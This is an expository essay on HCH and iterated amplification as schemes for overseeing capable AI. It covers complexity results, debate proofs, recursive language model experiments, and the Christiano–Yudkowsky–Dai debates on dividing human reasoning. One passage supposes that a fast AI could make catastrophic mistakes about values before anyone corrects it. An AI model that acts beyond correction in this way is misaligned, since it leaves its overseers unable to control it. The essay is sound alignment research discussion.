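The team might be unsafe even if every message is safe. One worker might ask "What does the user want?" and another "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions sound harmless, but together they produce a plan that pursues a possibly mistaken description of the user's values. Christiano thinks H would need to understand this danger and deliberately avoid it, so keeping messages small is only part of the solution.

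### Limits on memory and access

The theorem about strong HCH needs unlimited storage, which no real computer has. Rejecting it for this reason while accepting the theorem about weak HCH and EXP would be inconsistent, because the strategy in that theorem may leave 2ⁿ questions open at the same time. Yang and colleagues' EXP result also sets no limit on the storage for paused contexts, because they treat that storage as a matter of implementation.

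If we instead require everything, including the open questions, to fit in polynomial memory, both versions of HCH solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. A computer with polynomial memory can run either one, and a chain of workers who pass notes can already solve every problem in PSPACE without pointers. Pointers still help in practice because they save H from reading the whole memory, and one terabyte can hold more text than a person could read in a thousand years.

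Pointers give workers access to stored data, but a worker must know which pointer to follow, or else the team has to read everything. Yang and colleagues note that recursion doesn't make a call's context any shorter than the input that call has to read. If the answer is one sentence in a long document, dividing the reasoning helps only once that sentence is in the context or the model has some way to retrieve it.

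Developers of language models now use pointers for this reason. *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025) describes agents that receive a short identifier instead of a large tool output and can pass the identifier to another tool without reading the data. In *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025), a model answered questions about graphs too large to fit in its context by looking up pieces of them.

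Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested pointers and sub-calls separately. Their system stores the user's prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The model sees only basic information, such as the prompt's length and first few characters, and writes code to examine parts of it or send them to other model calls. They used GPT-5, which could read 272,000 tokens at once, with the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. The table gives scores out of 100 on two tasks:

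| System | Questions about 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million tokens) | Comparing pairs of entries (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Sub-calls, but the prompt is in the context | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Stored prompt, no sub-calls | 88.0 | 43.9 |
| Stored prompt, sub-calls one level deep | 91.3 | 58.0 |
| Stored prompt, sub-calls up to three levels deep | 92.0 | 76.0 |

With the documents, nearly all of the improvement came from storing the prompt. Sub-calls added only a few points to that, and they were useless on their own because the prompt didn't fit in the context. Each answer depended on a few documents, which the model could find by searching.

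The second task fits easily into GPT-5's context, but the model has to consider almost every pair of entries. Sub-calls made a large difference on this task, although the test had only 20 questions. The work on such tasks also grows much faster than the input. A 300-page book has almost 4.5 million groups of three pages. If a point becomes clear only when someone sees three particular pages together, a team that doesn't know which ones may have to try millions of combinations.

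## From complexity classes to real people

Weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP. It is tempting to conclude that a large enough team of real people could answer questions far beyond any one of them, but this requires four further assumptions:

1. A real person can do whatever the proofs ask of a polynomial-time H.
2. The proofs still hold when H's decisions come from human judgement and not from a known program.
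3. H knows how to split the question.
4. Running a program by hand counts as the kind of reasoning we want from the team.

The theorem also requires perfectly trained models, which is a separate problem.

### Whether to take P literally

Hubinger assumes that H can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing harder. In the comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, one reader combined this with the assumption that nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P. Rohin Shah replied that if both assumptions were true, nobody could build a machine that solves problems people can't. One of them therefore had to be false, and Shah thought the assumption about people was "pretty wrong".

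Shah gave two examples. The first is SAT, the problem of deciding whether several variables can each be set to "true" or "false" so that every clause in a list holds. A clause is a condition such as "A is true or B is false". SAT is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in NP, but Shah can solve any SAT problem with fewer than ten clauses. The second is multiplying a trillion numbers together. This is in P, but at one multiplication per second it would take a person almost 32,000 years.

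(As Shah admitted, SAT with fewer than ten clauses is technically in P. The clause limit removes the growth that makes SAT hard.)

Complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size, but a person has a fixed amount of both. Aaronson (2019), replying to a reader in *NP-complete Problems and Physics*, makes the related point that P versus NP concerns infinite families of questions, such as whether any given graph has a certain property, so it makes little sense to ask which class a single question belongs to.

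Even for computers, complexity classes are a poor guide to what is feasible. An algorithm that takes *n*²⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but Lipton (2011), in *Testing Galactic Algorithms*, considers it unlikely that anyone could run it on a reasonable problem. For *n* = 10, a computer that performs a billion steps per second would need over 3,000 years. SAT is NP-complete, yet Vardi (2010) reported that programs routinely solved SAT problems with more than a million variables. This doesn't contradict the theory, because NP-completeness is about the worst case.

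A system can also be very useful without solving anything outside P. Another reader of Hubinger's post imagined asking a general AI to estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine design, which it does by inventing a better way to solve the equations. The problem didn't require exponential computation, but nobody had written the program yet.

Hubinger replied that what the proofs mean in practice is debatable, and that one could reasonably treat them as something like analogies that show how powerful the proposals are in theory. Shah also found them useful this way, and compared them to a proof that a learning algorithm would eventually find the best solution under ideal conditions. Those conditions never hold in practice, but Shah has much more faith in an algorithm that started from such a proof.

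### What the proofs ask of one worker

We can avoid the dispute about P by looking at how much work one person has to do. Suppose a worker has 15 minutes to answer a question about Rule 110 with a starting row of 150 cells and *t* = 2¹⁵⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵. The row, the step number and the cell number take up about 243 characters. The worker has to write three sub-questions of this length, which takes about 12 minutes at one character per second and leaves about 3 minutes to look up the result.

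With a row of 1,000 cells and *t* = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, writing the sub-questions would take 80 minutes, and the worker has only 15. Shah is therefore right that a real worker reaches a fixed limit. But at this limit, the tree is already carrying out a computation of 10⁴⁵ steps, far more than anyone could ever run, so the worker's time limit is not what prevents the team from running such a computation.

Accuracy might seem a bigger obstacle, because the proofs assume that H never makes a mistake. If H gets one reply in a thousand wrong, a tree that finds a cell at step 20 contains about five million mistakes among its 5.2 billion calls, and these mistakes can spread up the tree.

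H can prevent this by putting every sub-question to three separate copies and using the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability *p*, the majority is wrong with probability less than 3*p*². H needs three majority answers and may also make a mistake, so H's own reply is wrong with probability at most

0.001 + 9*p*².

If *p* is 0.00101, this comes to about 0.001009, slightly less than *p*. The error rate therefore stays at about one in a thousand however deep the tree is. Each question needs nine sub-calls instead of three, which raises the total at step 20 from 5.2 billion calls to about 1.4 × 10¹⁹.

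This only works if the copies make their mistakes independently. If a question is misleading, all three copies may give the same wrong answer.

### Human judgement as an oracle

The next assumption concerns how a proof uses H. In an interactive proof, a limited checker questions one or more powerful *provers*. In June 2025 Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate paper, proposed a rule of thumb that a result about such proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. In the safety schemes the checker is a person, and we can ask people questions but can't rewrite them as a formula.

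This excludes the usual proof that a single prover is enough for PSPACE, because it turns the problem into a polynomial. For example, we can write Rule 110 as

*b* + *c* − *bc* − *abc*,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the left, centre and right cells. The pattern 110 gives 1 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 1, and 111 gives 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. Unlike the original rule, the polynomial also has a value when *a* is 7.

Suppose the prover claims that five of the eight patterns give 1. Adding up the polynomial over all eight patterns should then give 5. With so few patterns the checker could do this alone, but with 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. Instead, the prover leaves *a* open and adds up the polynomial over the four combinations of *b* and *c*, which gives 3 − *a*. The checker confirms that the values for *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 add up to 5. Then the checker picks a random number for *a*, such as 7, and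 the prover has to defend the value there, which is −4. They do the same with *b* and *c*:

| Round | The prover sends | The checker adds the values at 0 and 1 | Random choice | The prover must now defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 − *a* | 3 + 2 = 5 | *a* = 7 | −4 |
| 2 | 1 − 6*b* | 1 + (−5) = −4 | *b* = 4 | −23 |
| 3 | 4 − 31*c* | 4 + (−27) = −23 | *c* = 2 | −58 |

At the end, the checker puts 7, 4 and 2 into the original polynomial and gets 4 + 2 − 8 − 56 = −58, so the claim passes.

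If the prover had claimed six patterns, the values in the first round would have had to add up to 6. The prover would then have had to send a different straight line from 3 − *a*. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random choice of *a* almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. The final calculation then exposes the lie. (In the real method, all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime number.)

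Suppose Rule 110 is replaced by a person who reads three yes-or-no facts about a plan and decides whether it is acceptable. The last step would require this person's verdict on a plan whose facts have the values 7, 4 and 2, but that question has no meaning. The checker could instead ask for the verdict on all eight combinations of the three facts and work out the polynomial from the replies, but with 100 facts that would take 2¹⁰⁰ questions.

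The same problem arises with a *random oracle*, a black box whose answer to each possible question was set once by a coin toss. Coin tosses could also set its answers to questions about 7, 4 and 2, but its answers would almost certainly not fit a single polynomial. With probability one, a single prover can't prove the answers to all PSPACE problems relative to such an oracle.

Two debaters take turns settling the facts, one trying to make the plan acceptable and the other trying to make it unacceptable. When they have settled all of them, the judge gives a verdict on one complete list of yes-or-no values. That is an ordinary question for a person, so the method works with any oracle. This version, which relativises, needs two competing debaters, whereas the original theorem needed only one prover.

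Something similar happens with NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The usual proof also relies on polynomials, and it uses two provers who can't communicate. To make the result relativise, the provers have to compete, and each must be able to cross-examine the other. The prover being questioned must answer each question without seeing earlier answers, which makes it hard to keep a false story consistent.

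Irving considered relativising necessary but not sufficient for a useful result. An oracle can represent the limits of human understanding but not those of the AI systems, which may also be unable to find the arguments they need.

### Whether the amplification proofs relativise

In Hubinger's proofs, each H carries out one step of a Turing machine, so they don't rewrite H as a polynomial. To check whether the proofs relativise, we can let the machine query the oracle at any step and continue with the answer.

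The PSPACE proof still works after this change. The message contains the whole tape, including the machine's question to the oracle. H reads the question, consults the oracle and adds the answer to the tape. If the oracle stands for H's own judgement, H just thinks about the question. The halving strategy still works for the same reason.

The EXP proof needs a small change because it assumes that a few cells one step earlier determine each cell, whereas the oracle's answer depends on every symbol in the question. If the question has polynomial length, H can ask for its symbols one at a time, put them together and consult the oracle. This takes polynomially many sub-calls instead of at most three, and the rest of the proof works as before.

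But a machine with exponential time can also write exponentially long questions, which no H could read. A cleverer strategy wouldn't help. Consider the problem of finding the oracle's answer to a string of 2ⁿ ones. The machine can write out the string and ask. In weak HCH, everyone's questions to the oracle have polynomial length, and a random oracle's answers to short questions contain no information about its answer to this one.

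So relative to an oracle, weak HCH solves exactly the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time using only short oracle queries. It can't solve more, because the computer that fills in the table of all short questions never needs to make a long query.

The team could carry out a calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps that regularly stops to get a person's opinion of a page of text. Pointers let H refer to a text with 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, but H couldn't read the whole text, so the team couldn't find out what H would think of it unless someone knew how to work this out from opinions of short passages.

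### Finding the right sub-questions

In Hubinger's proofs, H's instructions already contain a Turing machine that solves the problem. A problem being in EXP only means that such a machine exists. One reader of the post illustrated the difference with a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The program runs in constant time, but nobody can write it until someone has found the proof.

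The *Factored Cognition Hypothesis* is the assumption that people can do any task by repeatedly dividing it until the parts are small enough for one person. To make this more precise, we can define an *explanation* of a statement *s* as a list of statements *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ together with the claim that if all of them are true, *s* is true. Each statement on the list can have its own explanation, so the explanations form a tree. The hypothesis then takes different forms for debate and for HCH:

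- For debate, every question must have a correct answer with a tree of explanations in which the judge can verify every statement at the bottom.
- For HCH, the team must actually return the correct answer to every question.

The second requirement is harder to satisfy because the tree may exist without anyone in the team finding it. For example, the number 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is not prime, and the explanation is a single multiplication:

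193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

In a debate, one side names the two factors. If the other side disputes the product, the judge only has to check the part of the multiplication where they disagree. HCH has no debater to supply the factors, so the team has to find them itself, which takes almost 194 million divisions if it tries every possible divisor in order.

An H who recognises the number as 2⁶⁷ − 1 can use a theorem in number theory which implies that each of its prime factors is one more than a multiple of 134. That leaves only about 1.4 million candidates up to the smaller factor. Both versions of the team find the answer, but the one whose members don't know the theorem needs about 134 times as many divisions.

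An HCH of unlimited size can often make up for a lack of ideas by trying everything. If H can recognise a correct answer, H doesn't need to know how to find one, because the team can run every short program, give each a share of the available steps and check the programs' outputs. Leonid Levin described this kind of search in 1973. It may take around 2^ℓ times as long as running the best program directly, where ℓ is that program's length in bits, or about 10³⁰ times as long for a 100-bit program.

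It is debatable whether such a search should count in favour of the hypothesis, because trying all possibilities doesn't simplify the problem as a good explanation would. But Shah sees no convincing reason to exclude brute force, because amplification aims to imitate a massive tree, perhaps with 2¹⁰⁰ people. Even with a billion people, Shah doesn't expect the team to reason as one person does.

Brute force also requires a way to recognise a good answer. A team can check a factor by dividing, but it can't test millions of transit systems to see which works best over the next ten years. To answer a question like this, someone has to know which considerations matter and how they relate to each other. People usually get better at this as they study a subject and form new concepts, and it isn't clear how a team could do the same when every worker starts afresh.

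### Running a program and understanding it

Some proofs assume that the team has the right program and runs it by hand. Shah found these less convincing than the proof for debate, because they simulate Turing machines and Shah doesn't expect a real system to work that way. The debate proof relies on narrowing a disagreement down to a point that H can judge, which is also the reason to hope that debate would encourage honesty in practice.

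Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this concern into a challenge for Christiano in 2018. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky imagines workers who each exist for a single day. They are intelligent but know only arithmetic, and they need the whole day to understand algebra. The challenge is to explain how a team of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. They aren't allowed to do it by operating a Turing machine that runs an AI.

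Training a neural network means adjusting its numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. The simplest methods calculate how steeply the error rises or falls as each weight changes, and move all the weights downhill. It helps to know the curvature as well, which is how these slopes themselves change. But a network with a million weights has a table of 10¹² curvature values, called the Hessian, which is too large to be practical. The Hessian-free method uses the fact that it only needs the curvature in one direction *v* at a time:

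curvature along *v* ≈ (slopes at *w* + ε*v* − slopes at *w*) / ε.

Here *w* stands for the current weights and ε is a very small number. Calculating the slopes twice therefore replaces the entire table.

Yudkowsky used the Hessian-free method as an example of an idea that no simple metaphor can convey, though he admitted it was slightly out of date because nobody used the method any more. We can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no comparable picture that would let someone without a mathematical grasp of calculus use the method in an engineering design. Even if there were one, a person who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

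Without the ban on running an AI by hand, the challenge would be easy to meet in principle. Workers who know only arithmetic can look up the steps of a Turing machine. Yudkowsky compares them to "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine." They could therefore run a program that invents the method.

Yudkowsky's reason for the ban concerns safety. In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, someone who speaks only English follows written instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. The replies are in good Chinese, but the person doesn't understand them and, as Yudkowsky points out, couldn't use them to order a favourite dish at a restaurant. Similarly, a team of good people operating a Turing machine has no influence on whether it does good or harm, because even if they may change a symbol whenever they like, they don't know which one to change.

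So whether simulation counts as reasoning depends on why we want people in the tree. If we only want the answer to a problem, they can produce it without understanding the program. But amplification also relies on H to decide what counts as a good answer. When H only looks up steps in a table, whoever wrote the program has made that decision instead.

The complexity class is the same in both cases. A worker who receives the question "Who wins from this position if the game stops after *k* more moves?" knows what it means and could notice an absurd reply. A worker who has to find the contents of cell *j* at step *t* may be helping to analyse the same game of Go without knowing it.

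Christiano replied that the case for amplification isn't that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned." In Christiano's view, the danger comes from specific optimization pressures inside a system, such as a search for whatever earns the workers' approval, and not merely from the fact that nobody understands all of it. The plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such pressures, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any, and repeat. Christiano agreed that a team could carry out a harmful search even if each of its members meant well, and that amplification works only if the team can improve without carrying out such a search.

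Yudkowsky also doubted that such a team would become capable enough. Suppose a neural network for playing Go chooses better moves the longer it runs, but only up to a point. We could train a second network to predict the first one's state after 100 rounds and continue from there. This saves time but doesn't raise the limit, because the training uses no outside score of which moves win. Similarly, amplification could only make people as capable as they would eventually become by thinking for longer. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a team of one-day workers of below-average intelligence would ever invent the wheel.

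Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but expected that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually arrive at good enough answers to the questions we face. The two disagreed about how far thinking can be divided up, and Christiano proposed settling this by experiment. Inventing an optimization method was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so Christiano hoped to find simple, concrete tasks on which the two would predict different results.

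## Knowledge and skills that cannot be divided

Whether a team can replace one person who thinks for a long time depends partly on what H knows and whether H can pass on that knowledge in pieces. In October 2016, well before the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano) proposed a way to state such limits precisely and gave an example with a proof.

### Reachability and obstructions

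A *policy* is a rule, such as a trained model, that assigns an output to every input. Let A be a policy that answers within a second. Its amplification, A⁺, is whatever H can produce in a day with help from copies of A. Christiano writes A ⪰ B if we would be at least as happy with A as with a policy B in any situation that might arise in practice.

A⁺ takes a day, so it's too slow to serve as the next model. Christiano therefore considers a class of policies that we can run efficiently, for example everything that a neural network with ten layers can do. A policy C in this class is *reachable* from A if

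- A⁺ ⪰ C, or
- some B in the class is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

Policy C is reachable from policy A if a chain of fast policies leads from A to C, and amplifying each policy gives one at least as good as the next in the chain. Ideally, every policy in the class would be reachable from the empty policy, which does nothing.

An *obstruction* divides the class into a lower group and an upper group such that no policy in the lower group has an amplification as good as any policy in the upper group. If some policies are unreachable from the empty policy, an obstruction always exists. We put the empty policy and everything reachable from it in the lower group, and the rest in the upper group. If amplifying a lower policy gave something at least as good as an upper policy C, one more step would reach C, so C would have been in the lower group. Conversely, a chain that starts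 in an obstruction's lower group can never leave it. A complete answer to what amplification can do would therefore consist of a strategy and an obstruction that meet, as the lower and upper bounds for weak HCH do.

Rohin Shah noticed a mistake in Christiano's informal version, which only requires each policy to be "no better than" the amplification of the one before. If A⁺ is good at law and C is good at chess, C counts as "no better than" A⁺ because neither is better in every situation, yet A⁺ is no use for training C.

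Chris Leong raised a more serious objection, that a worse policy may amplify better than a better one. Suppose A guesses when it lacks the answer, while B replies "I don't know". Users might prefer A, since some guesses are right. But an H who combines twenty of A's replies can't tell which are guesses, whereas B's replies show H where more work is needed. The definition allows the chain to go through B but gives no way to know that B is the right choice. Leong didn't find the definition very useful without a method for choosing, and doubted that one was feasible.

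This weakens any claim that a policy is reachable, because the chain may exist without anyone finding it. Obstructions are unaffected because they have to hold for every policy in the lower group, including the ones that are worse but amplify well.

### A random function in H's brain

Suppose that H's brain contains a random function *f* that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. After someone reads a string to H at one bit per second, H can say its value. There is no other way to learn the value. Apart from *f*, a computer could imitate everything H does.

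Let the amplification procedure last N seconds. The lower group contains every policy that a computer could carry out with an oracle for *f* that accepts only strings of at most N bits. The proof that this is an obstruction has two steps:

1. Amplification never leads out of the lower group. H hears at most N bits during the procedure, so the computer can use the restricted oracle to imitate H. It can use the same oracle to imitate every copy of A, because A is in the lower group. It can therefore imitate A⁺ too.
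2. Some policies are outside the lower group. The values of *f* on strings of N + 1 bits are independent of its values on shorter strings, so the computer can only guess them. If N is 3, there are 16 strings of four bits, and the chance of guessing all their values is 1 in 65,536.

The proof allows any amount of computing time and any number of copies or rounds, so the N-bit limit applies to every round. Pointers don't raise this limit, because H still has to hear the string. If H has a day, N is 86,400, which is about 10,800 characters at eight bits each.

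Christiano distinguishes three cases:

- If *f* is only random bits, nobody loses anything, because any other random bits would be just as good.
- If *f* contains important information about H's values, the system will not fully understand what H wants. Christiano thinks it could still avoid terrible outcomes, leave people in control and keep up with its competitors, and learn about their values later.
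- If *f* contains information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, a system without it may lose to one that has it.

Christiano considers only the last case a real problem. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, argues similarly that a system can get the details of values wrong as long as it avoids major catastrophes, which are easy to recognise. One reader of the 2016 post was less confident, because a computer thinks so fast that a mistake about what counts as terrible could be catastrophic before anyone corrects it. Christiano had already conceded that such a system would have to be especially cautious or risk doing terrible things in the short term.

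### Translating a sentence

People have some skills that they can use but can't explain. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, gave the example of translation. Someone who has seen many French sentences and their English equivalents has learned a function from one language to the other. They can apply it to a whole sentence but can't inspect how it works.

The French words *il a plu* can mean "it rained" or "he was liked", because two verbs share the form *plu*. A French speaker who reads *il a plu toute la nuit* ("it rained all night") or *il a plu à ma mère* ("my mother liked him") doesn't notice the ambiguity, but a worker who sees only the first three words can't resolve it.

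Amplification was designed for people who can't do a whole task, and OpenAI assumes they can still identify its parts. A translator, by contrast, can do the whole task but may be unable to say what its parts are.

Dai saw no way for a team working in small pieces to match a good machine translator except by simulating the machine. Each worker would then be a "human transistor" whose knowledge of French made no difference. Christiano proposed instead that one part of the team work out what the sentence means and another express that meaning in the second language.

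Dai asked how this would work for a sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. The sentence has 20 words, so it can be split in two at 19 places. For each split, Christiano would ask for the most plausible meanings of both parts, and then which pairs of meanings fit together. Splitting the parts in the same way, down to single words, takes 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion, questions about what a phrase means. But the sentence contains only 210 different phrases, so storing the answers would remove nearly all of the repetition.

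The number of questions is therefore manageable, but it is less certain that the answers would be good. Dai chose the sentence because it has a second, less obvious reading, and Christiano wasn't sure the team would find that reading without searching a large database of sentences.

Dai also pointed out that this method replaces the skill of translating with the skill of explicitly analysing idioms and grammar. In 2018, machine learning systems could learn to translate, but not to do so by applying linguistics. If the sub-tasks are harder to learn than the whole task, distillation fails even when the division is correct. Christiano agreed that this is a general restriction on iterated amplification.

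The proof about the random function doesn't apply to translation. It relies on long strings having values that are independent of everything else, whereas the meaning of a sentence is related to the meanings of its words. Dictionaries and published translations also record a lot of what a translator knows, and a team might still be able to recover the skill from such sources.

### A textbook on general relativity

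The loss in translation occurs because H sees too little of the sentence. With 15 minutes and permission to read the whole sentence, H could translate it. In another example, from Christiano's 2016 post, the difficulty doesn't depend on small messages. The team has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but H works for one day and has never encountered calculus.

Nothing H could read or hear in a day may be enough to make H understand general relativity. If so, no copy of H ever understands the subject, and the understanding has to be spread across many copies. Together they still have to write individual sentences that explain it correctly.

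Some of the work is easy to divide. General relativity predicts that Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 43 arcseconds per century, and workers who know only arithmetic can calculate this number if given the formula. It is much less clear how they would decide whether a reader is ready for the formula, or notice that an explanation of it is correct but misleading. Yudkowsky's later challenge about Hessian-free optimization raises the same difficulty for inventing an idea.

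The example also applies to amplification with trained models, because more rounds don't add new knowledge. Under some assumptions, repeated amplification of the empty policy approaches a limit that Christiano calls Ω, which is very similar to HCH. Amplification can't reach anything that Ω can't do. If nobody can organise copies of H to write the textbook, nobody can design an amplification procedure that produces it either.

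This makes it possible to look for obstructions using people alone. Christiano thought the most interesting one to study was work with concepts slightly too complicated for any one team member to understand, a problem that ordinary methods of collaboration mostly don't address. In 2016 he considered amplification less tractable than the other research problems on the list and recommended it to researchers with a philosophical focus.

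### The impoverished overseer

Christiano responds to the translation example by continuing to split tasks and accepting the loss. If no worker sees a whole sentence, the team will translate less well. After enough rounds, it may know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano calls the H of such a team an *impoverished overseer*, who can answer only the billion most common questions.

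A dictionary alone is a poor substitute for knowing the languages. Melby (1995) observed that replacing words one by one requires no real knowledge of either language and usually gives disappointing results. Translated this way, *il a plu à ma mère* could become "he has rained to my mother".

Christiano hopes the team can recover lost skills by learning from the outside world. It could study published translations or question human translators, and record what it learns in notes as detailed as anything a trained model might contain. H would then only need to be able to use sources well.

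But a human translator who reads whole sentences can also receive the misleading messages that small questions were supposed to keep out. If the team asks the translator only about fragments, it loses the same information as before. Christiano accepts that using outside sources requires weighing the benefits against the risks, and he sees some progress in separating this problem from training the model.

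*Paul's research agenda FAQ* suggests another source of implicit knowledge. Amplification could start with a question-answering system that had learned from all of Wikipedia but was kept too limited to do anything dangerous. Much of the system's knowledge would then come from data rather than from H. The theorems about HCH don't cover this, because in HCH everything comes from H.

William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) offers a useful test of what an impoverished overseer can do. If H only ever receives messages from a finite set, we can record H's reply to each one and replace H with the list. Anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that this H could do it. The sets that Christiano considered, with between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ messages, would be enough for all greyscale pictures of about 6 to 24 pixels, or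 for roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English. (More words fit than in a random list, because ordinary English is predictable.)

Saunders concluded that people first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and that such a system then learns from that instead of learning to reason from people. This made Saunders more nervous about whether the approach would work.

Christiano offered some evidence from a game in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows and a judge decides between them. One says it's a cat because it has pointed ears, and then that an ear is pointed because two lines meet at 60 degrees. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that this "pretty strongly suggests" that amplification can classify images by following the same steps in reverse.

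Three informal rounds are weak evidence. A team without a debater also has to find the ears itself, just as it would have to find the factors of a large number. Even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has about 50 million pairs of pixels that could be the ends of a line.

### Why a sub-question has to discard 5 bits

To restrict H to simple questions, the team must be able to turn complicated questions into simpler ones. Christiano measures a question's complexity by how rarely it turns up at random. With base-2 logarithms, a question that turns up once in 10⁸ attempts has a complexity of about 27 bits, and one that turns up once in 10³⁰ has about 100 bits.

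When a question is divided into 16 sub-questions, each sub-question must lose about 5 bits of information about its origin. Four of these bits offset the choice among the 16 sub-questions, and the other is needed because only half of the random questions come from dividing another question.

The calculation explains why translation suffers. "What can *plu* mean?" could come from thousands of sentences, so it easily discards 5 bits. A question that includes the rest of the sentence could come from very few and may be no simpler than the original. The team therefore has to discard information about context, which a translator uses to choose between the word's meanings.

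Some questions have too few possible origins to become simpler in this way, so the plan also requires those questions to be simple enough to be safe for H.

### Universality and a small core

The plan works only if the impoverished overseer is still *universal*, meaning that enough copies of it could carry out any reasoning that works. This kind of universality differs from the ability to run any program, for which the eight entries in Rule 110's lookup table are enough.

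A universal team doesn't have to know everything. Christiano expects that it will fail to solve some problems because it lacks knowledge, including some that a single person can solve. It needs to be good at finding and using whatever information is available.

If an overseer who answers only simple questions is universal, those questions and the overseer's answers form a *core* for reasoning. A giant lookup table of the answers, used often enough, could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. If people are universal at all, some core must exist, since every question that a person can express in a lifetime, together with the answers, would form one. The difficulty is finding a core small enough for people to check.

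Christiano considered this a natural problem for philosophically minded AI researchers. He thought that if amplification works, it is about equally likely to use an explicit core that we understand or a messy one learned from people. An explicit core would make the method much easier to analyse.

### The 2019 definition

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to turn this hope into a provable condition. The idea is that the team should be better informed than any computation C somewhat simpler than the team.

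To find out what the team believes, we ask it. C may not answer questions, so we have to infer its beliefs from what it does. If a chess program gives up its queen, for example, we might conclude that it expects to win anyway. The definition allows every reasonable way of making such inferences, and the team has to do better than all of them. (Christiano doesn't say exactly what counts as reasonable and calls this the biggest source of informality.)

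We can't require the team to be closer to the truth about every question. A forecaster who sees dark clouds is right to raise the chance of rain, but some days with dark clouds stay dry. Christiano therefore compares the two sets of beliefs from the perspective of an outside observer. Let E be the observer's expectation and E₁ the team's. The team *dominates* C if

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X, where Φ is any sufficiently simple fact about what the team and C believe.

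For example, suppose the observer learns that the team gives a 30 per cent chance of rain and C gives 80 per cent. If the team dominates C, the observer should also give a 30 per cent chance. C's forecast makes no difference because the observer trusts the team to have used everything useful that C knows. A system is *ascription universal* if it dominates every C when it has slightly more resources than C, for instance *k* times the budget for some constant *k*.

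How hard this is depends on how C reasons. If C draws conclusions from a set of general rules, the team can follow the steps and see that the rules predict past data well. By Bayes' theorem, this makes the rules more likely to be true, so the team can adopt them and reach the same conclusions. If C designs a better program and relies on it for good reasons, the team can learn those reasons from C.

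Christiano worried more about opaque computations that "just work". For example, a program might fill a large table with numbers according to some mathematical rule, and one entry might turn out to predict the stock market. The other entries may also contain accurate information about the economy, but they are unlabeled, so the team has to find out what each one refers to and whether to trust it. Christiano hoped that this search would not be much harder than finding the program, but he had no proof.

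The definition also has a problem when the overseer is impoverished. Suppose the observer knows that a bit X is 1, while the team gives that a 50 per cent chance. The left side of the equation is then 1 and the right side is ½, so the team doesn't dominate any computation, however simple. The same problem arises for an observer who has heard H's value for a string of N + 1 bits, and for a French speaker who judges a team that has lost its French.

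One could choose an observer who lacks the same knowledge, but then someone has to decide whether that observer's judgement is good enough, and Christiano admitted that this risks begging the question. A reader saw no reason to trust such an observer's perspective over one's own. Christiano replied that people should still be pretty happy to learn that, if they didn't know much chemistry, they would expect good results from an AI. He blamed the difficulty on the definition and expected to replace it.

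### Evidence and doubts

Alex Zhu doubted that a team could reproduce mathematical intuition. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) considers a theorem-proving AI that works like Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician famous for sudden insights. Zhu accepted that people can check Ramanujan's results by reasoning in explicit steps, as later mathematicians have done for most of them, but saw no reason to think such steps could replace the intuition that produced the results.

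One reader replied that the stories about Ramanujan exaggerate. In one of them, a friend reads out a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. For one house, the numbers to its left have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction.

If the street has *n* houses and the house is number *x*, the condition becomes *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which we can rewrite as

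(2*n* + 1)² − 2(2*x*)² = 1.

This is Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long known how to solve with the continued fraction of √2. One solution is 577² − 2 × 408² = 1, which gives house 204 in a street of 288. The reader thought an experienced mathematician could see the connection within a minute.

So this insight does break down into steps, at least in hindsight. But each step is easy only for someone who recognises Pell's equation, which takes years of practice with equations. The example doesn't show whether workers without this experience would find the steps.

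Another reader accepted that a team could reconstruct such reasoning but questioned how many resources it would need. To dominate the AI, the team would have to work out how and why it succeeds, which might require new theories. The resources needed could grow much faster than the AI's budget, and then no constant *k* would be enough.

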